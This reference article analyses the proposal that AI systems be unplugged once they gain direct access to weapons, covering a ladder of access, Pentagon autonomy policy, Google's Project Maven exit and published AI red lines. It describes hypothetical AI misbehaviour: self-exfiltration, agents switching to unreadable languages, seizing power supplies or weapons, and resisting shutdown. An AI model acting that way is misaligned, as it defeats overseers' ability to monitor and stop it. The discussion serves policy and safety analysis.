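# Direct access to weapons as a reason to switch off or withhold an AI system

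## What the weapons criterion says

The weapons criterion is the proposal that people should switch off an AI system, or decline to deploy it, once it has direct access to weapons. Its best-known statement comes from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped*, an interview at the TED conference in April 2025, he listed the points at which he said the AI industry would want to "unplug" a system. According to Coconote's transcript of the interview, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, Schmidt stated the criterion in one sentence: "Another one would be direct access to weapons." He did not define "direct access" and moved on to systems that copy themselves.

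Direct access to weapons could cover very different arrangements. Armed forces use AI to sort drone footage, pick out vehicles, match targets with aircraft and, in some cases, steer a munition into its target. All of these uses involve some kind of access to weapons, but most leave the firing to a person. Here, direct access means that an AI system's outputs can aim or release a weapon without a separate human act. This is a working definition, since those who proposed the criterion gave none.

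### A ladder of access

Suppose a surveillance drone films a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher. An AI system could take part in what happens next at any of five levels.

| Rung | What the AI does | What a person still does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Summary | Condenses six hours of video into a note: one large vehicle arrived at night and has not moved | Works out what the vehicle is, and everything after that |
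| 2. Nomination | Marks the vehicle as a probable launcher and adds it to a list of targets | Checks the identification and decides whether to attack |
| 3. Recommendation | Ranks the aircraft and missiles within range and puts one first | Chooses the weapon and plans the strike |
| 4. Preparation | Fills in coordinates, weapon and timing, so that the strike needs only an approval | Approves or rejects |
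| 5. Release | Fires | Nothing, or at most steps in to stop it |

The ladder was devised for this reference and is not an official scale, though similar scales were published earlier. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, set out five levels, from a human who deliberates about a target before any attack down to a program that selects the target and attacks with no human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted those levels for a proposed set of legal rules. Both scales measure how much of the choice of target stays with a person. Neither covers summarising footage or recommending a weapon, though much of the recent argument about language models concerns tasks like these.

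The lower rungs describe ordinary practice. The US military's main targeting platform is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, image-recognition models in the platform find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around them. The user picks a target, compares the available strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack. An algorithm can propose and rank those assets, so the platform as a whole reaches at least the third rung.

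The language model inside Maven is harder to place. Anthropic's Claude has filled that role, and a former chief technology officer of Maven said language models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Those tasks sound like rungs one to three, but the account describes what such models can do, not what Claude did in a given strike. The arrangement also raises a problem for the criterion, because it is unclear whether "the system" with access to weapons is the model or the whole platform around it.

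There are fewer examples of fully autonomous weapons, and analysts disagree about them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly perceive, select and attack a target with no operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the V2U as the closest anyone has come and says nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, although it later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Read literally, a rule against software that can release a weapon would have ruled out the Harpy, which had one narrow function, thirty years before Schmidt spoke. He presumably meant more general systems, but he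 didn't say so.

### Strict and loose readings

On a strict reading, an AI has "direct access" only if it can release the weapon itself, which puts the line between the fourth and fifth rungs. This is close to the usual test in law and policy. Sari (2026) notes in a working paper on target selection that most definitions of an autonomous weapon system depend on whether it can select and engage targets without human intervention. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Anthropic put its own red line in about the same place.

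Weapons that fire on their own while a person watches raise a question even under the strict reading. This arrangement is commonly called "human on the loop", meaning that operators can monitor and halt an engagement, whereas with a "human in the loop" a person selects the target (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts the supervised kind as autonomous. They are also autonomous under the working definition here, because the weapon hits the launcher unless somebody intervenes. Sharkey objects to giving operators only a short time to veto an attack, for the related reason that it reverses the usual presumption in favour of protecting civilians. His example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

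OpenAI has used a different and in some ways narrower test. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that the company's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon relies on keeping its models in data centres and off "edge devices", meaning the weapons themselves. The reasoning is that a weapon which must act in real time can't depend on a connection that an enemy may cut. But in drones like those already flying in Ukraine, a small vision model on a cheap on-board computer often makes the split-second judgement about whether something is a target, and everything else happens in the cloud. A distant model could therefore drive every step up to the trigger. Where a model runs seems a poor guide to its access to weapons. A data-centre model whose coordinates go straight to a missile battery is on the fifth rung of the ladder, while a model inside the drone that only steadies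 the camera is not on the ladder.

A loose reading moves the line down to the second rung, where the AI's output first singles out something to attack. *Defining Autonomy* offers the fullest case for looking at software in this way. Its argument is that the lethal decision has moved from the munition to the program that fuses the sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs the drones, so the definition of an autonomous weapon system should cover that program as well. The formal definition it proposes is not actually very loose, since it keeps the test of selecting and engaging without further human intervention. The looseness comes in a later sentence, which extends the Pentagon's rules to any military AI agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". A note about a parked truck can lead to a kill. On that wording the line has no obvious floor, and the first rung falls under it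 too. (The paper's aim, it should be said, is to help the United States field more autonomy, not to switch any of it off.)

The strict reading is easier to state, but it relies heavily on the approval at rung four. If the person at the screen accepts whatever the software proposes, the fourth rung differs little in practice from the fifth. Sharkey calls it "unacceptable" for a program to select a target that a human must then approve, because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and stop looking for contrary evidence. He cites M. L. Cummings's experiment with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who worked by approving them were significantly less accurate. Speed makes this worse. GZERO Media (2026) relays a reporter's account of checks quietly eroding in current US targeting.

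*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for time-critical defence. Five seconds would stop the most mechanical kind of approval, but it is much less time than Sharkey asks for to deliberate on what the target is, whether the attack is necessary and who else might be hurt. Someone looking at the truck by the wood could confirm in five seconds that it is still there, but probably not that it is a launcher.

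### Access that people grant

The other items on Schmidt's list were self-improvement that people can't control, and systems that copy themselves out without permission. Both are things a system does, and Schmidt speaks of computer systems that "decide to exfiltrate themselves". But people normally give a system access to weapons: an armed force buys it, an engineer connects it to something that shoots, and a commander permits its use. A model doesn't end up inside a missile battery's control system merely by becoming more capable. The contrast isn't perfect, since developers also choose to set up the training runs in which a model might improve itself.

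A person can also make the same machine more or less autonomous. Albergotti (2025), in *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold*, gives the example of a drone that a pilot flies remotely, then switches to autonomous mode once a target has been identified so that jamming can't stop it. Just Security describes the reverse case with Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves. Anduril markets them as needing only a supervisor, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator still makes the final call on each target. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon acts autonomously depends partly on "the choice to let it do so".

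If people grant a model access to weapons, they can also refuse or remove that access and leave the model running for everything else. Schmidt's word "unplug" leaves out this option. A model that summarises drone video may also be drafting supply orders in another office. Shutting it down everywhere because one unit connected it to a launcher would be strange, unless the model had done something to bring the connection about.

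Schmidt described that exception at Harvard in December 2025, when he warned of AI becoming so autonomous that it might decide "to get access to weapons", as The Sociable's *‘I hope AI becomes a new religion because I benefit’* reports. In this case, the system gains access without anyone granting it, for example by breaking into a control network or tricking an operator into handing over credentials. This belongs with self-copying, and the case for switching off the model itself is much stronger, because the model's conduct is the problem and closing one connection leaves it free to look for another.

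Withholding an AI system means not supplying it for a particular use, or not deploying it at all, while withdrawal means ending or switching off a system already in use. A developer withholds its model if it won't let anyone connect it to launchers, and withdraws it if it cuts off a targeting unit that has worked with it for months. Withdrawal is usually more disruptive, because other people have by then built their work around the system. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon involved both. Anthropic withheld Claude from fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance by refusing to drop its restrictions on those uses. The withdrawal came from the customer, when President Trump then ordered federal agencies to move off Claude within six months.

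### Controlling weapons and building them

An AI that controls a weapon poses a different danger from one that helps somebody make a weapon. Schmidt has raised both. In remarks reported by Quartz, he included weapons and cyberattacks among the "bad things" that faster invention would bring. In the TED interview, he discussed the spread of cyber and biological capabilities through openly released models separately from his list of reasons to unplug an AI.

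Helping people make weapons and controlling weapons call for different responses. A chatbot that explains to a chemist how to make a nerve agent has no access to any weapon. The danger is in the information it provides, so developers can look for it by testing the model before release, and switching the model off afterwards does not take back the instructions. Even a mediocre model is dangerous if somebody connects it to a missile battery. Testing the model alone won't reveal that connection, but breaking it ends that particular danger at once, except from missiles already launched. Cyberattacks can involve both kinds of danger, since an AI agent that writes malicious code and launches it has built a weapon and used it. In this reference, the weapons criterion concerns control.

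### Five conditions for a tripwire

A tripwire is a condition named in advance that should trigger a set response, such as switching a system off. Weapons access can work as a tripwire only if all five of these requirements hold: the condition is defined, someone can notice when a system meets it, someone has the power to act, that party is willing to act, and acting changes the outcome. This list, like the ladder, is original to this report.

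Depending on the definition of direct access, the drone's AI meets the criterion when it puts the truck on a list or only when it fires. A workable rule would have to specify what level of involvement counts and whether the rule applies to the model, the platform or the weapon.

Even with a perfect definition of direct access to weapons, a developer would find it difficult to notice when its system had such access. A request for a vehicle's coordinates can look the same to the developer whether an analyst will read the answer or a launcher will act on it. OpenAI said that classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, would help it verify its conditions on human control. Transformer quotes a source with knowledge of the negotiations who told The Verge that classifiers could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack. Withholding a system is easier in this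 respect than withdrawing it, because a customer who wants a new use written into a contract has to ask for it, while withdrawal depends on somebody monitoring use after delivery.

The party able to shut down an AI system is often not the one willing to do it. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, reported Schmidt's view that safety will require someone "ready and able" to shut such systems down. A developer might be ready but not able. A source told The Verge that if the government judged an action legal, OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block it. *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes that the military own the software that directs its drones, partly to insulate it from "CEO-level decisions". The military would then be able to shut the system down, but it may not be willing, because it wanted the AI connected to weapons.

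Schmidt himself gave a reason to doubt that people would be willing to act on any of his criteria. Moments after listing them, he said that stopping things in a globally competitive market "doesn't really work". He also has a stake in the question. Transformer reports that companies he leads supply Ukraine with the Bumblebee, a drone that can carry out the rest of an attack on its own after a human selects the target. Schmidt could consistently say that the Bumblebee doesn't meet his weapons criterion, because a person picks what it hits. Someone who reads "direct access" as covering any software that aims a weapon would disagree.

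The fifth condition is the easiest to overlook. If the developer withdraws its model and a competitor's model does the same job the next week, the truck by the wood is in as much danger as before. Something like this happened in 2018, when Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, and Palantir replaced it soon afterwards. Replacement is not always quick, though. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in 2026 that he could not easily switch from Claude to other models, because fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work. A refusal that does not prevent the use can therefore still delay it, and the value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses the time to build in better human control.

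## Human control rules and Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, 2012 to 2023

In November 2012, long before Schmidt named his criterion, Ashton Carter, then US deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it the world's first policy on the subject. Horowitz's Pentagon office wrote the January 2023 revision, and a further update was pending when Just Security discussed it in July 2026. Both the 2012 and 2023 versions bind the people who grant a machine access to weapons. They allow officials to approve that access under conditions and do not treat it as a reason to switch a system off.

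### What counts as autonomous

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once somebody has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, but it may do nearly everything else by itself, including finding, tracking and ranking candidates, timing the shot and homing in. The second, third and fourth rungs of the ladder therefore count as semi-autonomous.

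An operator may select either a single object or a "specific target group", a term the 2012 directive left undefined. The 2023 glossary counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a particular model of tank. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, considers this the most significant clarification in the revision, as he writes in *NOTEWORTHY*. In the earlier example of the truck by the wood, an officer who sends a missile at that truck is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer instead sends the missile to search ten miles of road for launchers of that model, the weapon is autonomous, even if it hits the same truck.

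The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion could matter for language models. A program in a data centre that ranks targets for an officer is arguably not a weapon system, in which case the directive would not cover it until someone connected it to a weapon.

### The senior review

A covered weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 text, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anything other than the target, and that lawyers have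 reviewed the weapon. They also check that it will keep to the time and area its commander intended. The limit on area is new, and Scharre reads the passage as barring the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

Many weapons, including semi-autonomous ones, are exempt from this review. Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack are also exempt, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Non-lethal, non-kinetic systems, such as some forms of electronic attack on equipment, are exempt too.

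The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Scharre points out that the officials originally had to request a waiver together, whereas now any one of them can. The 2023 waiver clause also drops the 2012 rule that the legal review could not be waived, though a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

It is hard to judge how strict the review process is because there is so little sign of anyone using it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told a reporter that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggests that nobody may have proposed a weapon that qualified, or that the Pentagon may have granted waivers. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, took the fact that no part of the department "has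 even tried" as perhaps the strongest proof of the review's rigour. That inference seems weak, since the review could just as well have gone unused because the exemptions covered everything the services wanted. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that, as of November 2023, a spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under assessment.

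### No human in the loop

Both versions of the directive require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither requires a human in the loop, although people often say the directive does. Horowitz says his office left the phrase out on purpose.

Senior officers have publicly misstated this policy. Allen quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who oversaw requirements for counter-drone weapons, as saying in 2021 that policy required a person to authorise each engagement. Mike Murray, a four-star general, said much the same about lethal force against people. Allen thinks Pelini's mistake had practical consequences, because Pelini believed policy forbade him to build in autonomy that is exempt even from the senior review. Human Rights Watch called the 2012 directive the world's first "moratorium" on fully autonomous lethal weapons,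 but Lawfare disputes that description.

The layout of the 2012 text probably encouraged the error. It listed the kinds of weapon that "may be used" and referred all others to the three officials for review, so a hurried reader could think that only the listed kinds were allowed. Horowitz told Defense One (2023) that the revision was meant to clarify that the list gave exemptions from review and was not a list of "what you can or can't do".

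According to a 2018 US government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), "appropriate" is a flexible term, and the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The primer explains that human judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not mean manual control.

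Horowitz gives two examples of weapons that he thinks meet the standard because an accountable person authorised the force beforehand. The first is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it, but the operator can switch it to automatic if more missiles arrive than anyone can track. The second is an imagined air-to-air missile that turns on its seeker after launch, looks for a target with a computer-vision algorithm and steers into whatever it identifies. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Under the working definition used here, the missile and the Phalanx in automatic mode have direct access to weapons, and the directive permits both.

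Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed an opportunity to clear up the ambiguities in the 2012 text. The complaint is fair, at least about the word "appropriate". If the required level of judgment changes with the circumstances, an outsider will struggle to tell when somebody has fallen below it.

Nuclear weapons are the exception. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz quotes, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using them.

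### Who can turn the weapon off

Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". A weapon that can't complete an engagement as its commander intended must end it or ask an operator for further input. The 2023 version also includes a principle the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which commits it to building AI that people can "disengage or deactivate" if deployed systems "demonstrate unintended behavior".

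This does not guarantee an off switch. Operators who can deactivate a function between attacks may be unable to stop an attack that has begun. Only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let a person halt an engagement under way, and the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be supervised. The 2023 revision also extended the exemption for supervised defences to weapons that operators supervise over a network. As Scharre explains, the 2012 exemption assumed that people were on the spot and could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

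The 2020 principle also differs from Schmidt's reason for switching a system off. It has people deactivate a system that does something unintended, so it gives them no reason to deactivate a weapon that selects and attacks targets exactly as its designers planned, even though that weapon has all the access Schmidt worried about. The directive also gives no say to the company that supplied the software, though a supplier can still refuse to go on supplying it, as Google did in 2018.

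### What Google supplied to Project Maven

Project Maven began in April 2017 because the military had more drone video than its analysts could watch. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, described software that would pick out 38 classes of object. He hoped it would let one analyst do the work of two or three. He said AI would "not be selecting a target" in combat "any time soon".

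Google won its contract that September, for 18 months. According to The Intercept (2018), the company tried to keep its role quiet by working through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. When the news broke in March 2018, a Google spokesman said the company was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine-learning toolkit, to help recognise objects in unclassified footage. He said the technology "flags images for human review" and was for "non-offensive uses only", as eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images* reported. Yet the Pentagon had asked bidders to help it interpret drone imagery so that it could better target strikes on the Islamic State. Software that marks a vehicle for an analyst can be harmless in itself but still be an early step in bombing that vehicle. Google's contribution was at roughly the first two rungs of the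 ladder.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, which amounted to a promise that it would have no direct access to weapons. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They thought the promise was inadequate because it ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses. They wanted Google to cancel Maven and pledge that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology to third parties, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). Their demand ruled out far more than Schmidt's later criterion would, because it covered warfare technology with or without direct access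 to weapons.

About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed their own letter. Managers had told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but leaked emails put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and suggested the work could grow to as much as $250 million a year, according to Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018).

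On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", as Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. Six days later Google published its AI principles, which excluded weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

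This wording might not have excluded Maven. An object detector's principal purpose is to find objects, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many steps lie between the yellow box on the screen and the bomb. Google's rule covered technology closely tied to weapons, but the contract it gave up was for technology further removed from them. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) also admits that the company "can not control all downstream uses" of its technology, which is what the protesters had been worried about.

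### Who took over the work

In this report's terms, Google withheld future work in 2018 but did not switch off or withdraw anything. Greene wrote that the company "honors its contracts", and it kept working on Maven until March 2019.

The protest did not end the Maven team's use of Google's software. According to a review in Lawfare of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and the team then kept using them while another company maintained them. Their use seems to have ended in early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work.

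Google also kept a small part in the project. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. Google's internal ethics review had approved that company. The principles left room for this because they called for Google to consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or building something to order, although this distinction hardly matters to an analyst using the system.

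Several other firms took on Maven work, but it is difficult to say which of them replaced Google. The Intercept (2019) linked Maven to Anduril, the weapons start-up. Microsoft received about $30 million in related subcontracts from 2019 and Amazon $20 million from 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics. Those subcontracts do not mention Maven. ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit* explains that Jack Poulson, the researcher who found them, inferred the connection from other subcontracts under the same ECS Federal deals. Palantir became the main industry partner, but it did not simply take over Google's work. Cukor had begun working with Palantir and others in 2018 on a platform to display what the algorithms detected. By May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to CSIS.

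Maven gives little reason to think that one company's refusal changes the outcome, because the Pentagon kept the programme and, for a time, the same algorithms. But Google made its departure about as easy for the Pentagon as it could. It gave nine months' notice, worked with the Pentagon on the handover and had built on a toolkit that anyone could download. A supplier might cause a real delay by cutting off a system that nobody else could maintain, but Google didn't try this, so Maven doesn't show whether it would work.

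According to Fortune (2026), the backlash against Project Maven made Google wary of any project for the US defence industry. This wariness lasted for some years, but Google dropped its commitment on weapons less than seven years after making it.

### Schmidt on nuclear launch and the speed of war

When Google won the Maven contract, Schmidt was executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, and also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology. He later chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence.

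In its final report of March 2021, the commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because they doubted that anyone could verify one and thought Russia and China would probably not honour it. They believed that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war as long as a human commander or operator authorised their use. Allen notes that they also saw no need for a broad rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

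Schmidt was blunter at Harvard in October 2023, saying that AI-enabled war moves so quickly that "you don't have time for a human in the loop." Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning*, which reported the remark, also said that US military law requires human control, the misunderstanding that Horowitz's office had tried to correct nine months earlier.

The commission's position and the Harvard remark are compatible, because a commander can authorise a weapon in advance and leave the individual shots to the machine, as with the Phalanx. Both are harder to reconcile with the criterion Schmidt named in 2025. If war is too fast for anyone to approve each shot, armed forces will want to give AI direct access to weapons, and they will want this most in the fighting where switching it off would be most dangerous for them. Schmidt may have meant the 2023 remark as a warning rather than advice, but the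 difficulty remains.

### The dispute over a ban

By then governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for nearly a decade, under a treaty on conventional weapons. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. They worry about accidents and about who would answer for an unlawful killing. They also doubt that a machine can tell fighters from civilians and weigh civilian harm against military gain, as the law of war requires. Human Rights Watch objected that the US directive makes it easier to keep developing such weapons, and that the United States would lose exclusive control over any that left the country.

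The US government replied in 2018 that automated identification and targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less risky for civilians. This is plausible for some targets. Horowitz finds it easier to imagine an algorithm that reliably recognises enemy ships or planes than one that judges whether a person is a combatant. So the case for precision is strongest when machines attack other machines in uncluttered surroundings, but much of the campaigners' concern is about attacks on people.

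The argument from speed is convincing for a ship under attack from a dozen missiles, which is why the directive exempts defences of that kind from senior review. It is weaker for a truck that has stood by a wood for six hours, because an officer has time to look at it again. Supporters of autonomy answer that an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely controlled weapon, which then fails unless it can operate on its own. Bajak found little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. Experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, despite officials' promises about control.

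Much of the disagreement is about when a human must decide. Campaigners asked for "meaningful human control". The US government rejected the phrase because, as Horowitz explains, it implies closer supervision than many existing guided missiles receive. On his account, the commander who sends out an autonomous aircraft to shoot down enemy bombers has made the decision and is responsible for the result. A critic can reply that the commander has decided about bombers in general and has never seen the one that the aircraft attacks. The 2023 directive partly supports this objection, since it does not count a general class of targets as selected by an operator. However, it requires an extra review, whereas the campaigners want a prohibition. The UN talks proceed by consensus, so the United States, which does not support a ban, can block one there.

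## Public lists of reasons to switch AI off, 2024 and 2025

The governments that debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations were worried about machines that armed forces would build on purpose. Schmidt, by contrast, first talked about unplugging AI because he worried that computers would begin to improve themselves and nobody would know what they were learning. He later added weapons to his reasons.

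### From one reason to four

In a Harvard talk called "Our AI Future: Hopes and Hurdles Ahead", Schmidt predicted that AI systems would eventually talk to each other, probably in a language people can't understand, and that their collective intelligence would then rise very rapidly. "We're going to unplug them all," he said, according to extracts that a user named Nikola posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. His main concern was recursive self-improvement, which usually means that an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further.

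He gave the example of a computer told to learn everything. It learns about French, science and politics, then learns that it needs electricity. It decides it needs more, so it hacks into a hospital and takes its supply. Nobody had given the computer control of the power. The example Schmidt gave in December 2025 is similar, except that the AI decides to get access to weapons.

In an ABC News interview in December 2024, Schmidt still gave self-improvement as his reason for pulling the plug. He wanted somebody to have a "hand on the plug", and Confino adds that people would need to make sure the AI couldn't counteract an attempt to shut it down. Weapons came up only as one of the bad things that faster invention might bring. Schmidt also said government has a role and cited the late Henry Kissinger's view that technologists shouldn't be the only ones making these decisions.

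By the TED interview of 11 April 2025, Schmidt's list had grown to four reasons: agents communicating in a private language, recursive self-improvement that people can't control, direct access to weapons, and systems that copy themselves elsewhere without permission. To illustrate the first, he asked the audience to imagine that they were agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and were exchanging messages in English until one decided that a private computer language would be more efficient. "The correct answer is unplug you, right?" he said in Coconote's transcript, because the people watching could no longer tell whether the agent was doing something terrible or something amazing. He called the ability to observe agents "a core requirement".

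Schmidt said these were points at which to unplug a system "metaphorically", so he may have meant something milder than cutting the power, such as ending one use of a model. He also left the list open, saying only that there was "a set of such things".

Schmidt objected to self-improvement "which you can't control" and to copying "without our permission", but he attached no such condition to direct access to weapons. Taken literally, the criterion would count against a system even if a government had tested and approved the weapon and put a commander in charge. He may have meant that only unauthorised access counts. That would fit his December 2025 remark and make it much easier for him to support military AI. But the criterion would then rarely apply in practice, because AI usually gets its access to weapons from an armed force that has authorised it.

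### Who else named these signals

Schmidt told the TED audience that "the industry believes" in his criteria. At Harvard he had claimed only that most people in the industry who had thought about self-improvement expected "a very serious regulatory response" once it began. They could expect that response without planning to unplug their own systems.

Self-improvement has the most support from others in the industry. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, named it as a worrying capability well before Schmidt's TED interview, telling Marketplace (2023) that an AI with the power to modify its own code would start "taking a human out of the loop". Suleyman's idea is narrower than Schmidt's. Schmidt told TED that recursive self-improvement is when a computer is off learning and people don't know what it is learning, which could happen without the system changing its own code.

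Suleyman later gave a fuller list, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI chief warns future systems may need "military-grade intervention"*. It describes an AI that can improve itself, set its own goals, act autonomously and accrue its own resources. He said that stopping such a system in five to ten years' time would take "military-grade intervention". In December 2025, The National (2025) reported him warning again about all of these traits except resources. Suleyman is describing what happens when the traits combine, whereas Schmidt treats each of his items as sufficient. Suleyman's list also leaves out weapons, which come up only as something people might need to stop the AI.

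The closest earlier list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, which agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the proposal the next day to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and the officials were enthusiastic.

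IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would forbid AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, which covers two of Schmidt's four items. It would also forbid them from seeking undue power, autonomously carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks, or consistently misleading their designers about whether they could cross the other lines. The line on weapons would bar AI systems from substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and from violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions. This line concerns making weapons, so an AI that fired ordinary missiles on an army's orders would not cross it.

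Another of the Beijing lines is against an AI taking action "to unduly increase its power and influence". An AI that broke into a missile battery's control system would presumably cross that line, but an AI that an officer had connected to the system would not be seeking power. The Beijing statement therefore arguably covers weapons access that an AI takes for itself, but not access that people grant.

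Lists that clearly include AI in control of weapons came after Schmidt's interview. On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations signed the call, according to its launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The Jakarta Post (2025) reported that the examples of possible red lines given at the launch included giving AI command of nuclear arsenals or any lethal autonomous weapons system.

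Global Call for AI Red Lines' later *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* is worded more carefully than the campaign's earlier text, and suggests a ban on weapons "used for killing a human without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". A gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would seem to be allowed, although it has direct access to weapons under the working definition used here. Unlike Schmidt, who put both kinds of example on one list, the campaign separates AI uses, meaning things people do with AI, from AI behaviours. It lists nuclear command and lethal autonomous weapons as uses and self-replication as a behaviour.

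The table compares the four lists. Only Schmidt presented his signals as reasons to unplug a system. The signals in the last three columns are examples of things to prohibit or limit.

| Signal | Schmidt at TED | Suleyman | IDAIS | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-improvement | Yes, if people can't control it | Yes, combined with other traits | Yes, without human approval | Yes, without human authorisation |
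| Self-copying | Yes, without permission | No | Yes, without human approval | Yes, without human authorisation |
| A language people can't read | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI in control of weapons | Yes, "direct access" | No | No | Yes, for nuclear launch and for killing people without meaningful human control |
| Help with making weapons of mass destruction | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
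| Seeking power or resources | No | Yes, combined with other traits | Yes | No |

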